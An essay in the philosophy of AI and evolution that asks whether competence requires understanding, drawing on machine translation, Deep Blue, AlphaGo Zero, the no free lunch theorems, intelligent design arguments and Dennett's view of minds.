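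Hofstadter had changed his mind before the second match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told The New York Times in February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping your wings. This is Shannon's second option, and it preserves the performer claim by no longer counting chess among the tasks that demand understanding. That can be an honest correction, because people did learn something about chess from Deep Blue, and Hofstadter at least said what he would still count as requiring thought, which was creating music and literature of real artistic quality.

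Deep Blue either played superb chess without understanding it, which contradicts the performer claim, or understood it in a way nothing like Kasparov's, which contradicts the likeness claim. The only way to keep both claims is to say that the understanding behind Deep Blue belonged to the human engineers and grandmasters who chose those 8,000 features. Nobody could rule that out until a machine learned a game without such help.

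### The box in the pen

For language, the sceptics had a better argument. In the 1950s governments spent heavily on machine translation, mostly from Russian. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, came to think that high-quality translation without human help was not feasible. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based the argument on a short story. John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

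In the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box, "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neither the dictionary nor the grammar contains that fact. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right meaning, except by some special trick that would fail on the next example.

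Bar-Hillel was arguing against an idea of Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a program could determine the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know about boxes.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right time.

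He also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a good program could cut them to about eighty. That would provide roughly 9 of the 15 bits of information needed to select the right rendering, but the remaining bits depend on knowledge of the world.

Some researchers replied by aiming for a lower standard of translation. Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, discussed the pen sentence and similar ones, and argued that fully automatic translation could still be "reasonably idiomatic". Oettinger (1963), who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique.

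John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, made a similar argument about speech in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that Furui (2015) summarises under the same title. Pierce had already chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding most work on machine translation. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Both hear the same sounds, so the native speaker must be guessing much of what was said from knowledge of the language and the subject. Pierce concluded that no machine could recognise speech in general unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He called the existing research a waste of money, and Bell Labs stopped doing it for some years. In 1989, *Implications of an Early Experiment in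 Speech Understanding*, a Bell Labs paper, still called it "arguably impossible" to turn speech into text without some ability to understand the message.

Bar-Hillel and Pierce both said that a machine must know what a human translator or listener knows, and both assumed that this would put the task out of reach. Neither said that the machine must also go through the same steps as the human.

### The knowledge principle

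By the 1980s many researchers had accepted that AI systems needed knowledge and had begun building it into them. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) stated this idea as the "Knowledge Principle", which holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains about its field, and only secondarily because of how it reasons.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to build at Stanford in the 1960s. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The ordinary rules of chemical bonding cut this to about 15 million, and further chemistry and one type of measurement cut it to about a million. Then the programmers added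 rules of thumb that chemists use to read another type of measurement, and one structure was left. Those rules supplied about 20 of the 25 bits of information needed to single out that structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that achieving the whole reduction by speed alone would take a computer 43 million times as fast, so it was easier to ask a chemist for the rules.

Programs like this, called expert systems, were useful but brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, they wrote, might diagnose a rusty car with measles. They proposed typing in common-sense knowledge. Douglas Lenat had begun a project called Cyc to do this, and they estimated that it would take under a million entries, two person-centuries of work, about $50 million and a decade. They expected that the system would then know enough to learn the rest by reading.

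They thought that a program that knows little learns slowly, so people would have to enter the first million facts by hand. Their list of things that colleagues wished were true included "If only our neural net were big enough". They made an exception for a few tasks with a fixed standard to reach, such as beating all humans at chess, where enough extra speed might succeed without any of their principles.

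Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. It grew to millions of entries but did not become the general-purpose reader of text that he and Feigenbaum had hoped for.

### Translation by counting

Bar-Hillel's full report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), included a section against the "overestimation of statistics". Thirty years later, a group at IBM built a translation system that relied almost entirely on statistics.

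The group had started with speech in the 1970s. Pierce was right that listeners depend on expectation, but IBM found a simple substitute for a native speaker's expectations by counting how often one word followed another in a large amount of text. If the sound is halfway between "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", the counts show that the first is more likely. By 2016 a Microsoft system was transcribing recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers, with roughly 6 percent of the words wrong.

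Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM described the method for translation in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). Call the French sentence f and a possible English translation e. The system should choose the e that is most probable given f. By Bayes' rule,

P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) ÷ P(f)

and since P(f) is the same for every candidate, it is enough to find the e that makes P(e)P(f|e) as large as possible. P(e) measures how likely anyone is to say e in English at all. P(f|e) measures how well the French words match the English ones.

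For example, "J'ai faim" literally means "I have hunger". The numbers here are invented to show how the two parts work together.

| Candidate e | P(e) | Probability of the French given e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 0.0000000001 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| I am hungry | 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| I am angry | 0.0000002 | 0.000001 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

"I have hunger" matches the French best, but English speakers rarely say it. "I am angry" is good English but a poor match. "I am hungry" is good English and matches the French reasonably well, so it scores 250 times higher than "I have hunger."

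The system got its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Suppose "la maison" is paired with "the house", and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, any French word might go with any English word in the same pair. But "la" and "the" appear together both times, so that link gets stronger, which leaves "maison" for "house" and "fleur" for "flower". Repeating this over many thousands of sentences produces a rough dictionary. One entry had "bravo" as the French for "hear", with a probability of 99 percent, because members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" and the French record has "Bravo!"

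A person who understood either language would not make that mistake, though in parliamentary debates it is hardly one. The group tested the system on 73 French sentences with a small vocabulary and judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. That was respectable for a system with no French grammar and no human-written dictionary. Statistical methods dominated the field by the 2000s.

The IBM system didn't overcome Bar-Hillel's objection, though. It translated one sentence at a time and judged its output by short runs of neighbouring words. Working from English into French, it could have chosen the playpen sense of "pen" only if the counts favoured it. For decades machine translation was useful but unreliable, and people who needed high quality hired translators to correct the output, as Bar-Hillel had recommended.

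The large language models of 2026 translate his sentence correctly and can produce the explanation that the toy box is too big for a writing pen. This is weak evidence, because the sentence has been in textbooks for sixty years and the models were presumably trained on them. A better test uses new sentences with the same difficulty. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed such a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which includes questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. By 2019 language models were answering about 90 percent of such questions correctly, and several of the challenge's supporters, including Davis, later published an account of its defeat.

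Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Weaver's idea of looking at enough surrounding words works if the program has first learned from an enormous amount of other text. Lenat and Feigenbaum were also right that knowledge was the bottleneck, but a big enough neural network could pick it up from text, without anyone entering a million facts by hand.

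None of this refutes the performer claim. Its defenders can point out that machines translated well only once they acquired the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel equated with understanding. Whether having that knowledge means a language model understands is a separate dispute.

### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The methods that beat Kasparov at chess did not work for Go. McCarthy, quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remarked that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the tree of moves. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess. Nobody had found a simple formula for scoring a Go position either, since all the stones are worth the same.

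AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so an advocate of imitation could still argue that its success came partly from copying experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, whose skill could not have come from imitation because it started from random play and trained on no human games.

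AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Before moving, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose them. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network, by gradient descent, so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the game's result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Samuel's program had learned in a similar way, but it used features that he supplied, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network was given only the positions of the stones.

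After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

The same paper reports a direct test of imitation, in which the team trained a second network of the same design on games between human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it was worse at playing Go.

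AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, also learned Go in a different order from human players. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, often right across the board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training, when it was already strong in many other parts of the game.

This removes the objection that Deep Blue had left open. DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules, the scoring, the fact that a rotated board is equivalent to the original, and the search method, but no understanding of how to play Go well. If there is such understanding behind AlphaGo Zero's play, the program acquired it without copying people, and it led to different and better moves. The likeness claim is therefore false for Go.

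### What the machines know that people don't

A program can still come to resemble human experts without being built to imitate them. DeepMind extended the method to chess with AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They found that many of these could be detected in the network's internal activity, which suggests that some ideas are useful to any chess player, human or machine.

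Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people don't know. They searched the network for patterns of activity that separated the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of human games. Then they gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than before. Four players is a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles, but AlphaZero's skill does seem to include things that are new to people and that they can learn.

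People judge one another's understanding by both performance and explanation. AlphaZero plays excellently, but it can't explain a move or say what a concept is for. It did none of the teaching itself, and a team of researchers had to extract the examples.

Another of those tests is how a player copes with an unusual case, and programs of this kind have an odd weakness there. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, whereas a strong human player would see the danger many moves earlier. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur and one of the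 researchers, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

How you interpret KataGo's losses to slow encirclement depends on what you already think about the performer claim. Its defenders can say that KataGo never understood what makes a group of stones safe, so its competence was less reliable than it seemed, as they would expect. Their opponents can answer that KataGo beats every human who doesn't know the trick, so a great deal of competence is possible with a patchy understanding of the game. Human experts also have blind spots, though few as large. The likeness claim can't be defended this way, because a program that outplays champions but loses to a slow encirclement plainly doesn't play as people do.

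### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines can learn from rewards), drew a general lesson from this history in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin. He argued that researchers keep building what they know about a task into their systems, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress stalls and somebody with more computing power wins by search or learning. The lesson is bitter because the researchers wanted the approach based on human knowledge to win. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

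Sutton's account of those four fields is mostly right, though Deep Blue fits it less neatly than he suggests because its features were set by hand. His lesson has some problems as a law about all of AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month, in "A Better Lesson", that people were still building in their knowledge, but in a different place. For example, people designed the networks that transformed computer vision on the assumption that a cat looks the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Brooks also objected to the cost of the computing power.

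Board games are also unusually well suited to Sutton's methods. A program can play itself millions of times for the price of electricity, and the rules determine exactly who won, which fully meets Ashby's condition that the designer be able to recognise success. Built-in knowledge helps more where data are scarce. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that in 2020 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, had a good deal of geometry and biology in its design. Sutton could reply that its 2024 successor dropped some of that geometry and did better. But the word "ultimately" makes his claim hard to refute, since any success for built-in knowledge can count as a temporary stage before computation catches up. A researcher who needs a working system in two years can accept Sutton's lesson and still reasonably build in knowledge.

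Even where Sutton's "bitter lesson" holds, it concerns how to build capable machines, not whether they understand anything. Sutton wanted machines that can "discover like we can", which keeps some of the old ambition to imitate people but applies it to how they learn rather than to what experts know.

Language models are the hardest case for Sutton to classify. They use more computation than any earlier system, and no expert wrote out grammar rules or everyday facts for them. But they learn by predicting text that people wrote, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge. For that reason, Sutton doubted in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they were a clear example of his "bitter lesson".

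## The demand for an intelligent source of information

AlphaGo Zero became skilled by learning from the results of its games. Since the 1990s, members of the intelligent design movement, which began in the United States, have argued that evolution needs a source of information too, and that only an intelligent being could have supplied it. Many of them accept that the earth is old, and some accept that species share ancestors. They usually leave open who the designer was, so they defend the maker claim without saying much about whether the designer's mind resembles ours.

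### Irreducible complexity

Darwin wrote that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight changes. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe argued that living cells are full of systems like that. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts that contribute to its basic function, and losing any one of them stops it from working. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which can't catch mice at all without its spring. His best-known biological example was the flagellum, a rotating tail that drives some bacteria through water. Behe reasoned that natural selection could not have favoured a half-built flagellum, because it would not have turned.

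This doesn't follow, because a part that is essential now may once have been only useful. The geneticist Hermann Muller described the process in 1918. We would die without lungs, but the fish we descend from also had gills, so for them an air-breathing organ was helpful but not essential. It became essential only after their descendants lost their gills.

Parts can also change function. Some of the flagellum's proteins closely resemble those of a syringe-like device that certain bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. The device shows that some of the parts can be useful without the rest, though it may well have evolved from the flagellum rather than the other way around.

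Behe conceded that a system might evolve by an indirect route, but he thought this became much less likely as the number of parts grew. In the book he gave no way to calculate how unlikely it was. Behe is right that nobody has a complete step-by-step history of the flagellum, but his concept fails to turn this gap in our knowledge into a reason to think that no such history exists.

### Measuring the help a search gets

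Dembski tried to put numbers on the argument. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare two searches for the same target. A blind search succeeds with probability p, and a search that has some help succeeds with probability q. They call the improvement, in bits, the active information:

active information = log₂(q ÷ p)

A lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, has 100,000 combinations. If somebody tells us that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations are left. Our chance of opening the lock on the first try is then 32 times as high, so the tip gives us log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. If the tip is wrong, we would have done better to guess at random.

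Their main example comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins wrote a program that searched for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each of which can be one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings, so picking out this one takes

28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits.

Dawkins's program started with a random string, made copies of it with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target line, and repeated the process. On its first run, it produced the line in 43 generations.

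Dembski and Marks analyse a simpler search, in which any character that lands in the right place stays there. The chance that a given character has come up right at least once in Q tries is 1 − (26/27)^Q. The search needs this to happen for all 28 characters, so

q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

while Q blind guesses at the whole line succeed with a probability of about Q ÷ 27²⁸.

| Tries | Blind search succeeds | Search that keeps correct characters succeeds | Active information |
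|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0 bits |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1% | 121 bits |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ | 52% | 126 bits |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 99% | 125 bits |

Dawkins did not describe locking characters in this way, but a program can do nearly as well without it. If each string has 100 offspring and each character has a 5 percent chance of changing, about 24 of the offspring will be exact copies of the parent, so the best one is almost never worse than the parent.

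Dembski and Marks are right that the help in this example came from Dawkins, who typed the target into the program. Dawkins himself had said that the program was misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. He wanted only to show how much faster cumulative selection is than starting afresh each time. But Dembski and Marks conclude more generally that such information "does not magically materialize" and comes from the programmer.

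Their formula can't support that conclusion because it measures how much better a search does, not what made it better. Even making more guesses increases active information. By their own calculation, 1,024 blind guesses count as about 10 bits compared with one guess, although nobody has supplied any knowledge of the target.

Natural causes can supply active information too. The sea has sorted the pebbles on Chesil Beach in Dorset, from the size of peas at one end to the size of potatoes at the other. Suppose one pebble in 16 on the whole beach is bigger than an egg, but half of those at the eastern end are. A person who happens to land at the eastern end and picks up a pebble has a 1/2 chance of getting a big one instead of 1/16, so the waves have supplied 3 bits of active information.

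### The no free lunch theorem

Dembski argued that natural causes could not provide this kind of help on the scale that life requires. His argument rests on a theorem about all searches of a certain kind, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, f, gives each candidate a score. An algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and chooses the next by looking only at the candidates and scores it has already seen. Let d be a list of the scores it gets from its first m candidates. Then for any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

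Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. So if all possible problems are equally likely, both algorithms have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. Any measure of success based on the scores therefore has the same average for both. An algorithm that does better than blind search on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the others.

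An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight ways to fill them. Whichever box you open first, it holds a prize in four of the eight cases. In the other four, whichever box you open next holds a prize in two. The third box holds a prize in one of the remaining two cases, and in the last case all three boxes are empty. No strategy can do better than this, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

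In *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski applied the theorem to evolution. Häggström reconstructs the argument in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Everyone accepts that a blind search through all DNA sequences as long as ours would almost certainly never find a working animal. By the theorem, no other algorithm does better on average, including mutation and selection. So if evolution succeeded, somebody must have fitted the algorithm and the problem to each other, and Dembski thought that only an intelligence could have done so.

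### Problems in nature are not a random draw

The weak point is the averaging over all possible problems. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, showed that drawing a problem at random from all of them is the same as drawing each candidate's score separately at random. If this held for living things, knowing how well one animal does would not help us predict how well another with almost the same DNA would do. Because every human baby is born with several dozen new mutations, a baby would then be no more likely to live than a creature with random DNA. But most babies are fine, so scores in nature are not independent.

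Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, worked out exactly when all algorithms tie. They tie only if shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always produces a problem exactly as likely as the original. Few sets of equally likely problems meet this condition. With four candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are 65,535 possible sets of problems, and only 31 qualify. That count alone doesn't settle much, since real problems might happen to form one of the 31. But Igel and Toussaint also proved that the condition fails for whole classes of realistic problems, such as those in which the best candidate is never right next to the worst.

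Showing that nature isn't a random draw defeats Dembski's proof that selection can't work, but it doesn't prove that selection works. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. But he adds that a search succeeds only if it suits the problems it meets, and that some sets of problems would favour an algorithm that always goes downhill. Biologists therefore need evidence that small changes in living things tend to have small effects, and that useful intermediate stages exist. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation provides some of this evidence for the optics of the eye.

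### Where the structure comes from

Dembski and Marks reply that if evolution works because nature has a helpful structure, then something has to explain that structure. In *The Search for a Search*, they argue that a good search must itself be found. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) formalizes the difficulty by proving that at most one search strategy in 2^b provides b or more bits of active information on a given problem. At most one in 1,024, for example, provides 10 or more bits, so a strategy picked at random is very unlikely to be a good one.

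The theorem is sound, but it again averages over all possibilities as if they were equally likely, in this case all possible searches. Nobody has shown that they are equally likely in nature. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes a similar objection about machine learning. Critics of these theorems often feel they must defend some other assumption about which problems are likely, when they should ask why anyone would assume that all problems are equally likely.

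Small changes tend to have small effects partly because of physics. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, point out that in ordinary physics most things interact strongly only with what is near them, so changing one part of an organism usually leaves most of the others working. If we ask why the laws of physics are like that, a theist may answer that God chose them. This is Hodge's argument about freezing water on a larger scale, and the flagellum plays no special part in it.

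The no free lunch theorem also does little to show that only minds can supply information, because it applies to minds as well. An engineer who tries designs and learns from the results is following a search algorithm in Wolpert and Macready's sense. If scores were independent, the engineer would do no better than someone picking designs at random. Engineers do better because the world has regularities and they have learned some of them. By Dembski and Marks's reasoning, we should then ask where the engineers got their information. They got much of it from the world, as Samuel's checkers program got its weights from its games.

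Dembski would reply that intelligence can create information and that natural processes can't. He still holds the second claim. Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), a podcast interview with him, presents as a law his principle that a search only redistributes existing information. If that is true, he needs a separate argument for exempting minds. An all-knowing God would not need to search, but that is part of what believers mean by God and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Dembski's law is close to Descartes's rule that a cause must contain at least as much as its effect, and Hume's shipbuilders pose the same problem for both.

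### Digital organisms

When people set up a process of variation and selection in an experiment, it is possible to list what they supplied. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported on computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for running time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of one program that could only copy itself.

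A program got more running time if it performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. For 1100 and 1010, it gives 1001. The programs had only one logical instruction, and to perform EQU they had to use it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions. The simplest operations doubled a program's running time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

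| Operations that earned running time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Populations that received no reward for simpler operations produced more distinct programs, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million in populations that did, but never evolved EQU. No particular simpler operation was essential, but some had to be rewarded.

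The team followed one successful population in detail. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Those 35 instructions meet Behe's test for irreducible complexity, yet they came together through mutation and selection. Of the 35, 22 were also needed for simpler operations, so many of the parts already had other uses. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had broken a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU had evolved through a step that was harmful at the time.

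The researchers wrote the ancestor program, chose the 26 instructions that programs could use, set the error rates and decided what to reward. Dembski and Marks can fairly say that the table of rewards was a source of active information, since EQU never evolved without the smaller rewards. But the table only lists which results earn running time, not how to get them. Someone who could check an answer but couldn't write the program could have drawn it up.

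Lenski's team expected critics to say they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex ability that could build on simpler useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer to Behe, who had argued that systems of this kind were very unlikely to evolve at all. But experiments with digital organisms cannot show whether the bacterial flagellum had useful simpler stages.

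### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. He wanted the circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The circuit had 100 logic cells, each of which reacts in a few billionths of a second, and many people thought it couldn't use them to tell apart waves lasting a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second.

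A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played it the tones, and bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the job perfectly. Only 32 of its cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he didn't know.

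Thompson chose the task, the chip and the way of scoring circuits, and the scoring took some skill. An earlier scoring method checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and it failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to adjust the score so that circuits that merely copied the input to the output would earn nothing. He needed to understand what makes a problem searchable, but not how the circuit worked, which he still couldn't fully explain afterwards. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, a weakness that a human designer would probably have avoided.

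On March 22, 2006, NASA launched three small satellites carrying the first computer-evolved hardware in space, an antenna evolved by Linden, Hornby and colleagues. It was an oddly bent wire that the team thought an expert would be unlikely to design. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a contractor's conventionally designed pair.

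The engineers supplied more knowledge than Thompson did. They decided that the antenna would be made of wire, limited its size, and wrote a scoring formula that weighted signals differently by angle. A simulator based on the known physics of antennas tested each design. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the first evolved antenna no longer met the requirements. The engineers changed the scoring, switched from four arms to one, and had a new antenna in less than a month. Dembski and Marks use this antenna as an example in *Evolutionary Informatics* and say that engineers contribute a model with adjustable parameters and a measure of each design's quality to such a search. This is accurate, but neither contribution includes knowledge of how to bend the wire.

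Intelligent people set up all three experiments, so none shows that a search can begin without a mind. But the experiments are evidence against the maker claim as people usually understand it, because the makers supplied a goal and a way to measure progress, and the search produced the design.

### Fodor on traits that go together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked natural selection on different grounds. He was an atheist and accepted that species evolved. But in a 2007 essay, "Why Pigs Don't Have Wings", and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, he argued that selection can't explain why animals have the traits they do.

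A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The animals whose hearts pump are the same animals whose hearts thump, so the two groups leave the same number of offspring. Biologists say that selection favoured hearts for pumping, and Fodor asked what could make that true. Breeders can tell us what they are selecting for. Starting in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia bred foxes for tameness, and many of the tame foxes also had floppy ears and curly tails. We know that the breeders were selecting for tameness because that was their aim. Nature has no aims, so Fodor thought that only general laws about which traits succeed could settle which trait was selected for. He argued that there are no such laws, since a trait that helps one animal may harm another.

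If Fodor is right, only a mind can select for one of two traits that always occur together. Ornithologists could still discover that a cuckoo chick benefits from pushing eggs out of the nest, but they couldn't say that cuckoos do this because of that benefit.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had already described a toy in 1984 that suggests an answer. It is a tube containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour, and a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. When you shake it, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. They would still fall through if we painted them red, but not if we made them bigger. The toy has no intentions, and we don't need a general law about toys to know that size determines which balls reach the bottom.

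Sober and other philosophers, including Ned Block and Philip Kitcher in a 2010 review of Fodor's book, made the same reply about living things. Two traits can always occur together while only one of them causes the animal to survive. Some heart pumps push blood in a steady stream, so patients who depend on them can live with little or no pulse. A patient whose heart thumped but didn't pump would die within minutes. Fodor objected that such "what if" statements need laws to support them. They do, but the laws of fluids and the facts of physiology are enough, without a special law of selection.

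His argument works better for traits that nothing could separate even in principle. If two descriptions refer to exactly the same cause, there may be no fact about which of them selection favoured. Biologists lose nothing by admitting that. Extinct animals present a more practical problem, because nobody can experiment on them. If two traits always occurred together in an extinct species, only one may have mattered, and there may be no evidence left to show which.

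## Dennett's argument that understanding is built from competence

If Sober's answer to Fodor is right, hearts are for pumping blood even though nobody intended them to. Dennett built a theory of the mind around facts like this. From the 1960s until his death in 2024, he argued that minds consist of parts that understand nothing, and that minds that understand arrived late in a world already full of competent things. He made the argument briefly in his 2009 paper on Darwin's "strange inversion" and his 2012 essay on Darwin and Turing, and at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017).

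### Ryle's regress

Dennett wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford under Gilbert Ryle, who had attacked a version of the performer claim in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Many philosophers assumed that people act intelligently by first thinking of a rule or fact and then acting on it, as when a chess player considers the principles of good play before moving a piece. Ryle pointed out that people can also think of rules intelligently or stupidly. A player may think of a sound principle that is irrelevant to the position on the board. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it, that thought would need another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever make a move.

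Ryle concluded that people do many things intelligently without consulting a principle first. Witty people make good jokes but can't give a recipe for them, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. He therefore distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true.

Psychologists face a similar regress. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1975) wrote that they must not explain intelligence by putting "clever homunculi at the control panels of the nervous system", because they would then have to explain why these little people are clever. He proposed dividing the work among helpers that are each less clever than the whole, and dividing it further until each job is simple enough for a switch to do.

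In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that Ryle's regress depends on two assumptions that don't hold for the same actions. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. This can hold only for things people do intentionally, since people digest food without knowing how. The second is that people have to call a fact to mind before they can use it. But someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it, usually without thinking about it. If calling a fact to mind just happens, as digestion does, it takes no know-how and the regress stops. If it is an intentional act, the regress never starts, because people often use facts without performing that act.

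Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. English grammar gives this view some support, because "she knows how to ride" has the same form as "she knows where to park", which is plainly about knowing a fact. But a beginner can watch a cyclist, learn that this is a way to ride, and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that the rider must know the fact in a practical way. Critics replied that this practical way of knowing is the same thing as Ryle's know-how.

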